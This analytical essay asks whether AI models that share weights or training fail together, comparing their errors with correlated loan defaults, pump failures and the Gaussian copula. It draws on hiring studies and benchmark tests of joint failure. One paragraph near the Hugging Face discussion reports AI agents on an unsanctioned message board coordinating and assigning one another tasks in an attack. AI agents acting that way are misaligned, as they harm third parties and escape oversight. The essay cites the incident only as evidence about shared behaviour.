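Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, for any level of recruiter accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off in total. One condition is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The other is that the firm hiring second does better when the firm hiring first chooses less accurately.

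Not every model of ranking errors meets these conditions. In the standard Plackett–Luce model, sharing a ranking has no effect, and with another kind of noise and 15 candidates it can help. If the algorithm is much better than the recruiters, firms do better sharing it than using recruiters. The losses in the worked examples are also small. Total quality falls by about 4% in an example with three candidates and normally distributed noise, and each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551 in another with three firms. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a tight bound on the welfare loss in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk in markets of that kind.

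Even a small loss of this sort falls outside the idea of systematic risk. Correlation between defaults makes a bank's losses more variable without changing their average, but in Kleinberg and Raghavan's market, sharing a model makes the average worse. This happens because the firms compete for the same people. Ten hospitals that use one model to read their own patients' scans don't compete in that way. Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that recruiters judge independently. Knight and Leveson's results are a reason to doubt this, and if recruiters share blind spots, firms lose less by replacing them with a shared model.

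### Many loans to one borrower

Bankers have a term, single-name concentration, for the situation that engineers describe. Suppose one bank lends $1 million to each of 100 companies, while another lends $100 million to a single company under 100 contracts. Both hold 100 loans, but nearly all of the second bank's risk comes from one company. This is idiosyncratic risk that the bank has failed to diversify, since the company could collapse because of its own fraud even during an economic boom. The bank could reduce the risk by lending to other companies, but not by signing a 101st contract with the same one.

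Copies of one model resemble the second bank's contracts, because the flaw is in one product and another developer's model may not have it. The Basel Committee's version of the one-factor model doesn't capture this kind of risk, because it assumes that a bank has so many small exposures that idiosyncratic risk averages out. Supervisors therefore limit large exposures by separate rules.

A standard measure of concentration, H, is the sum of the squared market shares. In a market of 1,000 deployments where one model has half and five others have a tenth each, H is 0.25 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.30. If copies err identically and different models err independently, the 1,000 deployments are only as diversified as about 3.3 (1/H) equally used models.

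The comparison to a bank is incomplete, because the second bank has its whole exposure on its own books. Each of the ten lenders has just one deployment, so only someone who looks across all ten, such as a regulator or an insurer that covers them, can see the concentration.

### Different models that err alike

The engineers' objection is convincing for exact copies. It would also hold for the wider market if switching to another company's model removed the shared errors. But models from different companies shared many of their wrong answers on the leaderboards, so switching would probably leave much of the overlap.

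Under Eckhardt and Lee's model, AI models could fail together without sharing any code, because some questions are hard for all of them. In that case there is no single part to repair, as there is with a miscalibrated pump. Knight and Leveson concluded that relying on chance to produce diversity may not work, and suggested that software designers might need to study common faults and design against them, as hardware designers do.

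A market with several models therefore has both kinds of risk. If copies of one model err identically and the errors of different models have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error across all deployments is

σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)H]

This is the earlier variance formula with 1/H in place of the number of holdings. The term with H is single-name concentration, and the other is systematic risk. If everyone uses one model, H is 1 and the variance is σ². If ρ is 0.5, roughly the figure from the trading experiment, the variance in the six-model market is 0.65σ². Spreading the deployments evenly over a hundred models would reduce it to 0.505σ², and spreading them further could not bring it below 0.5σ².

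At that correlation, half of the variance in a complete monoculture comes from concentration, which using other models can reduce, and half is systematic. If ρ were 0.1, concentration would account for 90%, and the engineers would be right about nearly all of the risk. These shares also depend on copies erring identically. If the correlation between copies is c, below 1, the concentration term in a market with many deployments of each model shrinks to (c−ρ)H. If c were no higher than ρ, running one model everywhere would be no riskier than running a hundred different models.

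## Do shared weights fix the correlation between copies?

Analysts need to measure c, the correlation between copies, just as they need to estimate how often two loans default together. Two copies of a model have the same weights, but this doesn't guarantee that their errors have a correlation of 1.

Shared weights alone don't fix the correlation between copies. Weights define a function that turns an input into a probability for each possible next word, so copies with identical weights produce identical probabilities when the whole input matches, including the prompt and any attached documents. Their words can still differ because most deployments pick each word partly at random, and identical weights don't guarantee matching outputs when the inputs differ.

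The correlation therefore depends on what the copies receive. Ten lenders that run the same model may all receive the same payslip from one applicant, or each may have its own applicants. Comparing different models on the same input shows how much correlation would remain if the lenders stopped sharing a model.

### Copies with the same input

Suppose that a model errs on input x with probability p(x), where the chance comes from the random choice of words. Two copies that receive x and choose their words independently both err with probability p(x)². Eckhardt and Lee's argument about separately written programs then applies, with runs of one model in place of programmers. Across all inputs, the correlation between the copies' errors is

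Var[p(x)] / [p̄(1−p̄)]

where Var means variance and p̄ is the average error rate. If the model answers each input the same way every time, p(x) is always 0 or 1 and the correlation is exactly 1. But suppose the model is wrong half the time on 10% of inputs and never wrong on the rest. Its average error rate is 5%, and the correlation is 0.47. A model that is always wrong on 5% of inputs would get the same test score, so the score doesn't reveal the correlation.

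Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the correlation between copies by drawing repeated answers from a single model. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the errors in those answers had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for six different models of similar accuracy. At an error rate of 15%, these correlations imply that when one run is wrong, a second run of the same model is also wrong about 83% of the time, and a run of a different model about 51%.

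Switching to another model achieved most of the available reduction in correlation, and switching developers added little. In Chen's wider pool of 15 models, errors on MMLU-Pro had an average correlation of 0.40 between models from the same developer and 0.38 between models from different developers. The gap was larger on a mixture of easier tests, where the averages were 0.53 and 0.46.

With c at 0.80 and ρ at 0.42, the variance formula for a market with several models gives 0.80σ² if everyone uses the same model, 0.53σ² in the six-model market, and 0.42σ² if deployments are spread evenly over a hundred models. Concentration accounts for slightly less than half of the variance in a monoculture. These figures apply only when every deployment answers the same question.

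Chen also tested whether the lower correlation improved results. Combining one answer from each of three similarly accurate models beat combining three answers from the best model by 2.7 percentage points, averaged over 60 random splits of the data. On MATH-500, a set of math problems on which different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, the advantage fell to 2.0 points and was not statistically significant. Chen says the benefit is supported in one setting but not established. The 0.80 also comes from one model on one test, and different sampling settings could change it.

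When firms use different models, many more applicants can get at least one interview, even though the models' errors overlap. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, about a fifth of applicants got no interviews when each of 20 firms picked a model at random. If all 20 had used one model with fixed ratings, they would have interviewed the same top quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would have got none.

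Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes an audit of nine commercial systems, three each for text, images and speech, on 11 datasets. In every group of three, the systems failed the same people more often than independent errors would explain. When one system became more accurate, the gains went mostly to people whom the other systems already classified correctly.

Organisations can also reduce the correlation without changing models, by adding randomness. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) discusses the philosopher Kathleen Creel's proposal that individual firms randomise their screening. She prefers this to a market of many deterministic algorithms. Randomness moves p(x) away from 0 and 1, but it can turn right answers into wrong ones.

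Suppose a model is always wrong about the same 5% of applicants, and each firm using it reverses one decision in ten at random. The correlation between firms' errors falls from 1 to 0.25, while the error rate rises from 5% to 14%. An applicant the model wrongly rejects would have a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten firms. Firms could limit the added errors by randomising only close decisions, but this would not help applicants the model confidently misjudges.

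### Copies with different inputs

Now suppose the copies receive inputs that are independent of one another. The only remaining link between their errors is the model's overall error rate, p. Someone who knew p could treat the errors as independent, like tosses of a coin with a known bias.

Before release, nobody knows p exactly, and this uncertainty creates a correlation. An error by one copy is evidence that p is high, which makes errors by the other copies more likely. For any given p, two copies both err with probability p². Averaged over the possible values of p, this becomes p̄² + Var(p), whereas independent errors would give p̄². The difference, Var(p), is the covariance between the two errors. Counting an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0, each copy's result has variance p̄(1−p̄), so the correlation is

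Var(p) / [p̄(1−p̄)]

The expression looks like the one for copies with the same input, but the variance is now over the error rates the model might turn out to have, not over inputs of varying difficulty.

Suppose that p is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. Its average is 3%, its variance is 0.0004, and the correlation is 0.0004/0.0291, or about 0.014. Even with this small correlation, the share of errors over 10,000 decisions has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, compared with 0.17 if the errors were independent at 3%. The lenders will find about 100 errors or about 500, and almost certainly not the average of 300.

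A correlation of 1 between copies can produce a smaller swing than this. Suppose ten lenders receive the same 1,000 applications, their copies make identical errors, and everyone knows the error rate is 3%. The share of wrong decisions then has a standard deviation of 0.54 percentage points. The swing is smaller because each decision is perfectly correlated with only nine others, whereas uncertainty about p correlates each decision weakly with all 9,999 others.

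Identical errors are worse for the applicants, however. About 30 of the 1,000 would get the wrong answer from all ten lenders, which would happen to almost nobody if the lenders made errors independently. An insurer that covers the lenders' total losses should therefore worry most about the uncertain error rate, while a regulator concerned with people whom every lender rejects should worry most about shared inputs.

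Even when no two lenders share an applicant, using different models makes the total number of errors vary less. If each of the ten lenders used a different model, and each model's error rate was independently 1% or 5%, the standard deviation of the overall error rate would fall from 2 percentage points to about 0.65. Different prompts can also help if they change the error rate. If half of the variance in p came from each lender's own prompt, the correlation between two lenders' errors would be about 0.007 instead of 0.014.

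Shared weights give the copies the same p under the same conditions, but they don't fix the correlation at 0.014. The correlation also depends on how much the party estimating it knows about p. A developer that has tested the model thoroughly may put the correlation near zero, while a lender that has seen only the advertising may reasonably put it much higher.

### An error rate that persists

When a bank applies the one-factor model each year, the shared factor M takes a new value, so a good year may follow a bad one. This is a simplification, since recessions can last longer than a year. An AI model's error rate is effectively drawn once, at release, and persists for as long as the model and its mix of inputs stay the same.

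Over ten years with 10,000 decisions a year, the lenders in the example should expect 3,000 errors in total. If the error rate were redrawn each year, good and bad years would partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total would be about 635 errors. With a single draw that lasts all ten years, it is about 2,000, so waiting does not average out the risk. A reserve large enough for one bad year would run out if the next year were just as bad.

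Persistence also makes the risk easier to discover. A lender that checks 1,000 decisions would expect to find about 10 errors if the model's error rate is 1% and about 50 if it is 5%, so it would hardly ever confuse the two. It could then stop using the model if the rate is too high. A bank learns much less about next year from a bad year, and by then it has already made the loans.

A persistent error rate is therefore worse than a recession for organisations that never check their decisions and better for those that do. Checking requires finding out the right answer, which is easy for a misread payslip but hard for a rejected loan applicant, because nobody sees whether that person would have repaid.

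### One model at several organisations

Real deployments rarely match either of these simple cases. The best evidence on other arrangements comes from hiring, where employers may give the same model different job descriptions or pay for a version trained on data about their own staff.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about four million applications that went through the screening software company pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 of the client's current employees from that of random people in the pymetrics database.

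In 42 cases, employers used exactly the same model. Because pymetrics stored each applicant's gameplay and reused it for 330 days, someone who applied to two such employers within that time got the same score from both. Here the correlation was built in, but it seldom mattered because very few people applied to two employers that shared a model.

Even when the models differed, they tended to reject the same people. Among applicants to four positions, 10% got a negative recommendation for all four, and among applicants to ten positions, 4% got one for all ten. If the decisions had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 42%, these shares would have been roughly 3% and 0.02%. The models had different weights but used largely the same games, and the people who served as negative examples also came from a common source.

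Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The companies all rejected the same applicant as often as they would have if they had decided independently. But Kline and colleagues had designed the applications to be equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for every company to turn down. The pymetrics applicants were real people whose suitability varied, and some of their repeated rejections may have been correct. The contrast therefore probably overstates how much correlation the shared vendor added.

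Some deployments start from one model and then change its weights, so they are no longer exact copies. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether such models fail the same people. In one experiment, classifiers were trained to detect earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some used CLIP, an existing image model, without changing its weights. Others retrained all of CLIP's weights, and a third group learned only from the celebrity photographs.

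The classifiers that shared no starting weights failed together most often relative to what their separate error rates implied, followed by those that used CLIP unchanged and then those that fully retrained it. The paper's conjecture is that CLIP's much broader training kept the classifiers built on it from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs. If so, shared weights can reduce common errors when the alternative is for everyone to train only on the same small dataset.

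Results for RoBERTa, an early language model, were closer to expectations. Systems that left it unchanged again had more similar failures than systems that retrained it. But a method that left 99.92% of the weights unchanged produced about as much similarity as one that changed them all, so the proportion of shared weights was a poor predictor of how similar the failures were. All these models are small by current standards, and the systems did different tasks, unlike ten lenders' systems that all read payslips. The result is therefore a reason not to infer a correlation from a model's ancestry, but it doesn't provide an estimate for current deployments.

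In *Generative AI Governance*, Krishnan, Parasurama and colleagues studied hiring at eight American firms, using records of 25,000 people who had applied for similar jobs at more than one of them. They first gave Meta's Llama 2 each CV and job description and asked whether the person should get a callback. The model could barely predict the firms' real decisions, and its errors were uncorrelated across firms. They then trained a separate version for each firm on that firm's own records. These versions predicted about as well as standard statistical models but, unlike those models, tended to wrongly reject the same people.

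The result for the untrained model is surprising, because a useless model can still be consistent. If it had rejected the same people for every job, its wrongful rejections would have been highly correlated. Its answers must therefore have varied from one job description to another, or hardly varied between people at all. Either way, identical weights did not produce correlated errors. The later correlation arose in versions with different weights, perhaps because training led each one to use similar features of a CV. The draft calls these findings preliminary and doesn't report how large the correlation was.

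*Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites research that suggests another reason separately adapted versions stay alike. In that research, a model's biases depended more on its initial training data than on later training to follow instructions. An organisation that adapts a model usually changes only the later stage.

Changing the prompt may not be enough either. Kim and colleagues cite a finding by Wu and colleagues that varying the prompt or the randomness settings did not eliminate the sameness of a single model's outputs. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studied agreement between models in games where they had to match or avoid each other's answers. The models that agreed most when they had neither goal also agreed more often when the goal was to differ. Agreement in these games is not error. Different models also agreed far more than the human benchmark of 14%, so shared weights can't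 be the whole explanation for the agreement.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face offers little clean evidence on whether shared weights make copies behave alike. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents on an unsanctioned message board joined the attack. But OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies two models behind it, one of which was the main driver. The agents were also exchanging messages and assigning one another tasks, so their common behaviour could have come from that communication as well as from shared weights.

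### Testing copies before deployment

Engineers can run a copy on any input they choose before anyone relies on it. Running it many times on one input gives an estimate of p(x), and running it on a representative sample gives an estimate of p. In the example where p is either 1% or 5%, a test with 1,000 inputs would almost certainly show which. This would nearly eliminate the correlation that came from not knowing p, but it wouldn't lower the model's error rate.

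Bommasani and colleagues used this advantage in the pymetrics study to learn what employment records alone could not show. They asked the company to run 939 past applicants through 495 of its models, including models for jobs the applicants had never applied for. No applicant failed every model, and even the least successful got a positive recommendation from 52.

Few people could apply for all those jobs, so the study also simulated applicants who applied more widely but only within connected groups of jobs. These applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance that every model would reject them below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently.

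If 1,000 such trials produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, which would mean 30,000 errors in ten million decisions. A developer's test may also be a poor guide to the error rate at a lender whose prompt or applicants differ from those in the test. The lender needs its own examples with known answers, and even these may not include a kind of payslip that first appears next year.

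Organisations can reduce the first two problems themselves because testing is cheap. Chen put the cost of the reported experiments, which covered up to 67 models, at about $270. A lender can test a model with its own prompt on several thousand old payslips before processing any applications, whereas a bank learns the value of M only after it has made its loans.

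## Do finance's models of joint default describe joint AI failures?

Testing can show how often one model errs and how often two err together, but it is harder to learn how often many fail at once, because such failures are rare. Bankers had the same problem with loans and addressed it with a formula called the Gaussian copula, which uses each loan's chance of default and how closely the loans are linked to calculate the chance of any combination of defaults. The formula has had a bad reputation since the 2007–08 financial crisis, but researchers have started to apply it to AI errors.

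### Li's formula

The copula came to credit from life insurance. Some annuities keep paying a surviving spouse, and insurers used to price them as if the two deaths were independent, though one death can make the other more likely. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *The formula that killed Wall Street*, describe how three researchers used a copula to allow for this "broken heart" effect and found that doing so reduced the value of such an annuity by about 5%. One of the three had taught with David X. Li, who went on to work for Canadian banks. In papers from 1999 and 2000, Li treated a company's default like a death and used a copula to link the default dates of many companies.

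The Gaussian copula became the popular version of Li's model. It links companies through normally distributed variables, as Vasicek's one-factor model had done. Vasicek's model covers only whether a company defaults within a set period, while Li's also covers when it defaults.

Banks used the formula to price slices of loan pools. The top slice loses money only if a large share of the loans default, say more than 20%. If each loan in a very large pool has a 2% chance of default and the asset correlation is 0.1, the chance that the slice loses money is about one in 28,000. If the correlation is 0.3, the chance is about one in 146, although the expected number of defaults is the same. The price of the slice therefore depends heavily on the correlation.

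### A different correlation for each slice

Traders could also use the formula in reverse to work out the correlation from a slice's price. This became routine after 2003–04, when banks set up standard pools whose slices had public market prices, including one pool of 125 North American companies.

The correlation is a property of the companies in the pool, so every slice of one pool should have implied the same number, but the top slice always implied a higher correlation than the middle ones. Traders called this pattern the correlation skew. For some middle slices, two different correlations fitted the price, and for others none did.

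A team at J.P. Morgan found a way to keep the formula in use. They fitted each correlation to an imaginary slice that starts at zero losses, such as 0% to 6%, instead of to the actual slice, such as 3% to 6%. This method, called base correlation, reproduced the market prices exactly, but only by allowing a different correlation at each level. The exact fit was therefore no evidence that the formula was right.

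The people who built these models knew this. A companion article, *A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014), reports that four of the five modellers who gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula in interviews before the crisis were critical of it. One called it "not a model but an elaborate interpolation". Modellers kept using it partly because accountants and risk controllers accepted it. A trader whose deal passed their checks could book ten years of expected profit at once, which raised that year's bonus.

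The skew alone doesn't prove that the formula gets the frequency of joint defaults wrong. Slice prices include a premium for bearing correlation risk, and a large premium on the top slice would raise its implied correlation even if the formula described defaults perfectly.

Sometimes the formula couldn't match prices at all. In May 2005, Standard & Poor's cut General Motors and Ford to junk status, and hedge funds with similar trades all tried to exit them. On some days after that, no set of correlations would reproduce the prices of the slices. The problem returned in 2007–08 and lasted much longer, because the cost of insuring the safest slices rose above the highest price the formula could produce at any correlation. Modellers had assumed that creditors always recover 40% of what a failed company owes them. They repaired the formula by letting recoveries fall in bad times, and it stayed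 in use.

### The losses of 2007–08

Felix Salmon's 2009 Wired article *The formula that killed Wall Street* blamed Li's formula for the crisis. MacKenzie and Spears, who borrowed the article's title, think most of this blame is misplaced. Banks that used the formula to trade slices of corporate debt did lose money, but a loss of around $1 billion doesn't destroy a global bank. The ruinous losses came from slices of pools of mortgage securities. Citigroup lost $34 billion on these, the insurer AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion.

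Investors had relied on the credit rating agencies to assess those slices. The agencies mostly used simpler Gaussian models, closer to Vasicek's than to Li's, and had very little data for them. In 2001 Standard & Poor's used a correlation of 0.3 between two securities backed by the same type of asset, such as subprime mortgages, the same as for two companies in the same industry. The default probabilities came from records that began in the 1990s and covered years when house prices rose almost continuously.

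Both inputs were too low, and the default probability may have mattered more. In the earlier example, with a default probability of 2% and a correlation of 0.3, the slice has a one in 146 chance of losing money. Doubling the correlation to 0.6 increases that chance to one in 40. Raising the default probability to 10% instead, with the correlation still at 0.3, increases it to one in seven. The losses of 2007–08 are therefore weak evidence about the copula itself, since a better formula with the same inputs would also have failed badly.

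The ratings also became less accurate because people used them. Two of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees had run programs that searched for the highest-yielding securities that would still earn a pool the top rating. Higher yields usually meant that investors considered a security riskier, so these searches tended to pick securities whose risk the ratings understated.

### Chen's test on AI models

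A loan pool's top slice loses money only if many loans default together. The closest AI counterpart is the all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every model in a pool gets wrong. In a June 2026 preprint, Chen measured this rate and compared it with the Gaussian copula's prediction. The main test used 67 models from 21 providers and 330 questions from MATH-500. All 67 models got the same 17 questions wrong, or 5.2% of the total.

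Chen fitted the copula to each model's error rate and to how often pairs of models failed on the same question. With one correlation for all pairs, it predicted an all-wrong rate of 2.1%. With a separate correlation for each of the 2,211 pairs, it predicted 2.3%. The shortfall therefore doesn't come from treating all pairs alike. (The separate correlations weren't mathematically consistent with one another, and the adjustment that made them so lowered their average from 0.78 to 0.74. Chen notes that this probably made the remaining gap look larger.)

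A one-factor copula can reproduce the observed 5.2% rate of joint failure, but only with a correlation of 0.89, whereas failures among pairs of models imply 0.78. Traders saw the same pattern in credit portfolios, where matching the price of the top slice required a higher correlation than matching the prices of the middle slices. A risk premium can't explain the pattern in Chen's data, because the data are counts of failures, not prices.

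An earlier version of Chen's analysis reported that joint failure was 32 times as common as the copula predicted. Most of that gap came from the familiar confusion between default correlation and asset correlation. Chen had entered the average correlation between the models' errors, 0.53, and the copula predicted that all the models would be wrong together only 0.16% of the time. The underlying correlation that reproduces how often pairs actually fail together, called the tetrachoric correlation, is 0.78. Using it reduces the gap from 32-fold to about 2.5-fold.

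### Why the gap grows with the pool

There is no gap for two models, because Chen fitted the copula to pairs. Chen then drew 60 random groups of each size from the pool and found that the gap widened steadily as the groups grew, reaching about 2.5-fold for all 67 models. Chen explains this with a common-shock model, in which all the AI models fail on a shared set of questions and err independently on the rest.

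Suppose that 5% of questions defeat every model, and that on the remaining 95% each model errs independently 10% of the time. Each model then has an overall error rate of 14.5%. Two models both fail on 5.95% of questions, compared with 2.1% if all their errors were independent, and the correlation between their errors is about 0.31. A Gaussian copula needs an underlying correlation of about 0.55 to match that pair. It then makes these predictions for larger pools:

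| Models in the pool | Actual all-wrong rate | Gaussian copula's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.95% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 0.02% |

The prediction keeps falling towards zero, even though the actual rate can't fall below 5%. Repeating Chen's early mistake of entering 0.31 instead of 0.55 would give a prediction of 0.05% for ten models, a twelfth of the correctly fitted figure.

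Eckhardt and Lee's idea of difficulty, the chance θ that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, shows where the two models part. The rate at which m models all fail is the average of θ^m across all questions. When m is large, θ^m is close to zero unless θ is close to 1. The all-wrong rate of a big pool therefore depends almost entirely on how many questions are nearly impossible for every model. In the example, θ is 1 for 5% of questions and 0.1 for the rest. In the Gaussian copula with one factor, the difficulty is

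θ(M) = Φ((t − √ρ·M)/√(1−ρ))

where M is the shared factor, t is the threshold for failure, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. For any value of M, this is less than 1. However hard the question, each model keeps some chance of getting it right, and in a large enough pool one of them almost certainly will.

Fitting the copula more carefully to pairwise error rates wouldn't help, because they don't determine how often all the models are wrong together. Chen proves this with three models, each wrong half the time. In the first case, there is a 25% chance that none is wrong and a 75% chance that exactly two are. In the second, there is a 75% chance that exactly one is wrong and a 25% chance that all three are. In both cases, any two models are both wrong 25% of the time, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the chance that all three are wrong together is zero in the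 first case and 25% in the second.

Critics of the Gaussian copula often object that it has no tail dependence. As defaults become rarer, the chance that one company defaults given that another has defaulted falls toward zero. Chen therefore also tried the Clayton copula, in which extreme outcomes continue to coincide. Fitted to the same data, it predicted an all-wrong rate of 2.6%, half the observed figure. In the common-shock example it does no better than the Gaussian, predicting about 0.5% for ten models. Tail dependence, as usually measured, is a property of pairs, and the Clayton copula also leaves every model some chance of being right on every question.

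The common-shock model is much the same as the engineers' beta-factor model, in which some failures hit every pump at once and the rest hit one pump at a time. Chen's 67 models have different weights and come from many companies, but their joint failures on these math problems look more like those of pumps with a shared fault than those of companies in a recession. Some copulas also include a common shock, based on a 1967 model by Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin, so the test counts against the Gaussian and Clayton copulas but not against every model of joint default.

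The 17 questions that all 67 models failed may not be impossible for every model. If each model had a 1% chance of answering a question, all 67 would still fail about half the time, so a pool of this size can't distinguish such a question from one that no model could answer. The next model released may also solve some of the 17.

### How much 17 failures can show

The 95% confidence interval for the all-wrong rate is 3.0% to 8.1%. Chen's 90% interval for the gap is 1.7 to 3.4 times the one-factor prediction. If the true rate were 2.3%, as the full pairwise copula predicts, a 330-question test would produce about eight joint failures, and 17 or more only about once in 500 tests, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

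Faulty grading is a more serious worry. A program compared each model's answer with a stored solution. If the stored solution is wrong, or the program rejects a valid way of writing the answer, all 67 models are marked wrong on a question that many of them may have got right. About nine such questions would equal the whole excess over the copula's prediction, though removing them would also lower the fitted correlation, so some gap might remain. Chen had already regraded all the answers once, after finding that the first grader had marked down long-winded models. The best model still scored only 84% on these questions, which seems low for such an established benchmark.

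A second set of 298 harder math problems gave a similar result. All the models failed on 13 of them, or 4.4%, which was 8.3 times the one-factor prediction. The models' errors were less correlated on this set, which lowered the copula's prediction, so the larger multiple doesn't mean that joint failure was more common. With the correlation from the first set, the observed rate would be 3.3 times the prediction. Both sets consist of competition mathematics, so the second is only a partial check on the first.

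Chen's programming test deals better with the grading problem, because it used only tasks on which the grader had accepted a known correct solution. All 18 models failed the same five of the 63 tasks. This was 3.1 times the one-factor prediction, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.2, but only 1.7 times the prediction of the full pairwise copula. Since this better version of the copula predicts about three joint failures, this test alone could hardly settle whether finance's models describe joint AI failures.

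The gap disappears on multiple-choice questions. Chen gave 52 models 130 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA-Diamond test, and for every question, at least one model answered correctly. Guessing probably explains much of this. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, so 52 models guessing independently would almost never all miss the same question.

To separate the effect of the format from that of the subject, Chen asked the same questions again without the options. Of the 79 questions with complete answers, all the models failed on ten, or 12.7%. The free-response test used 18 models instead of 52, which weakens the comparison because a smaller pool fails together more often. The result also depends on the graders, a panel of five language models. The all-wrong rate is 3.8% if any one of them can approve an answer and 24.1% if all five must approve it.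 The experiment is good evidence that joint failure is more common when models have to produce their own answers, but not that the copula underpredicts it.

Lenders' tasks include both two-option choices and open questions. Approving or rejecting an applicant is a choice between two options, so a model can be right by luck. Reading an income figure from a payslip is an open question with many possible wrong answers. The copula's shortfall on math problems is a reason to distrust it for payslip reading, though nobody has tested it on that task.

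### A closer fit on true-or-false questions

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same formula. They turned each of 4,183 medical exam questions into two true-or-false items, one with the correct answer and one with a wrong answer. Twelve language models judged all 8,366 items. The fitted underlying correlation averaged 0.55, with about 0.7–0.8 between models from the same family and 0.4–0.5 between models from different families.

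Turkmen and colleagues then used the fitted copula to generate artificial errors and compared these with the real ones. The rates at which pairs of models failed together necessarily matched, because the copula had been fitted to those rates. A better test was how often none, one, two or more of the models were wrong on the same item. The artificial errors closely resembled the real ones on this test too, and the copula correctly predicted that nine or more models would seldom be wrong together. They concluded that the Gaussian copula is an appropriate model of how language models' errors depend on one another.

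The two findings can both be right. The gap Chen found is smaller in small pools, and Turkmen and colleagues had 12 models instead of 67. A guesser also had an even chance of getting each of their items right, so 12 models guessing independently would all be wrong on only one item in 4,096. They checked the copula's fit by comparing two sets of bars on a chart, using the same data they had fitted it to. This is a fair test where the bars are tall, but it would be easy to miss a twofold error in the height of the shortest bar, which is the only one Chen's test concerns.

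The copula may therefore be adequate for some purposes and badly wrong for others. Turkmen and colleagues use it to calculate the lowest error rate that any method of combining answers could reach with an unlimited number of equally correlated models. For true-or-false questions with error rate ε and underlying correlation ρ, this floor is Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ). The figures from the common-shock example give a floor of 7.7%, but a majority vote among very many models in that example would be wrong only on the 5% of questions that defeat them all. The copula thus somewhat overstates the error rate of voting, although it greatly understates the chance that every model fails. A hospital that wants at least one of ten models to notice a tumour would underestimate its risk of missing one, while a hospital that goes by the majority would overestimate its risk of error.

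Difficulty can also enter the model through the individual probabilities of success. *Ensemble Routing for Prompt-Adaptive Cost-Aware LLM Inference* (2026) describes a Gaussian copula in which each model's chance of success is estimated separately for every prompt. If those estimates reliably identified the hard questions, they would already account for much of the shared failure, leaving less for the copula to explain. But that would require predicting from the prompt, before anyone has marked the answers, that nearly every model will get a question wrong.

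### A similar failure in both fields

In both finance and Chen's math tests, a single correlation that fit ordinary outcomes was too low for the most extreme one. This supports comparing AI errors to systematic risk, because both kinds of data depart from the same simple model in the same direction. It also means AI developers shouldn't use that model to estimate how often everything fails at once. A regulator who used pairwise correlations and a Gaussian copula to decide how much protection ten lenders need could repeat the mistake traders were already correcting for in 2004.

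This support is limited, however, because any system in which a few conditions make every component fail will produce more joint failures than a smooth model predicts. That is true of pumps and separately written programs as well as loans, so the resemblance doesn't show that AI errors are closer to loans than to pumps. It also concerns only the skew. The mortgage losses had other causes, including default rates taken from unusually good years and investors who searched for weak points in the ratings. Nobody yet has a comparable reason to exploit a copula for AI errors, but people would if an insurer or a regulator used one to set charges.

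AI developers can also count joint failures directly, which banks could not. In the one-factor model, a year of loan defaults corresponds to one question put to every model, so a bank would need centuries of records to count its worst years. Chen's 330 questions are already enough for a rough count of joint failures. If every model fails on the same 5% of questions, 10,000 questions with reliable answers would be enough to estimate that rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. The copula is therefore useful mainly for joint failures too rare to count, where its predictions are least reliable.

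## Are AI errors steady biases or sudden failures?

A loan default has a date and a creditor who has lost money. AI errors were similarly clear-cut in Chen's tests, which classed each answer as right or wrong, but many AI errors are harder to identify. Suppose a lender accepts used cars as collateral and a model values them 0.2% too high on average. No single valuation would look wrong, but the lender would have slightly too little collateral across its loans.

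A steady bias is an average error in one direction that repeats from decision to decision. Drift is a change in a system's average error over time. A sudden failure is an event with a specific date on which a system clearly stops working, comparable to a default on a loan.

A model's weights don't change after release unless somebody changes them, but drift can still come from new inputs, such as payslips in a new layout. A new version can also cause drift, whether it has new weights or only new standing instructions and filters around the old ones. So can feedback, when people adapt to a model's output or the next model learns from it.

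### What averaging does to a bias

Variance ignores any error in the average itself, so a formula that includes bias has to measure errors from the right answer. Suppose n errors each have an average of b and a variance of σ², and each pair has a correlation of ρ. The expected square of their mean is then

b² + ρσ² + (1−ρ)σ²/n

The first term is the bias, and the other two are the variance formula. Adding decisions shrinks only the last term, so diversification doesn't remove a bias, just as it doesn't remove systematic risk.

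Suppose the car valuations are 0.2% too high on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 5% and are independent from car to car. If the lender values 10,000 equally expensive cars, the bias adds up to the price of 20 cars, while the random errors partly cancel and typically add up to the price of 5. The total bias grows in proportion to the number of cars, while the total random error grows with the square root of that number. The two are equal at 625 cars, when each is the price of 1.25 cars. A lender with 10,000 cars therefore has to account for a bias that a lender with 50 could ignore.

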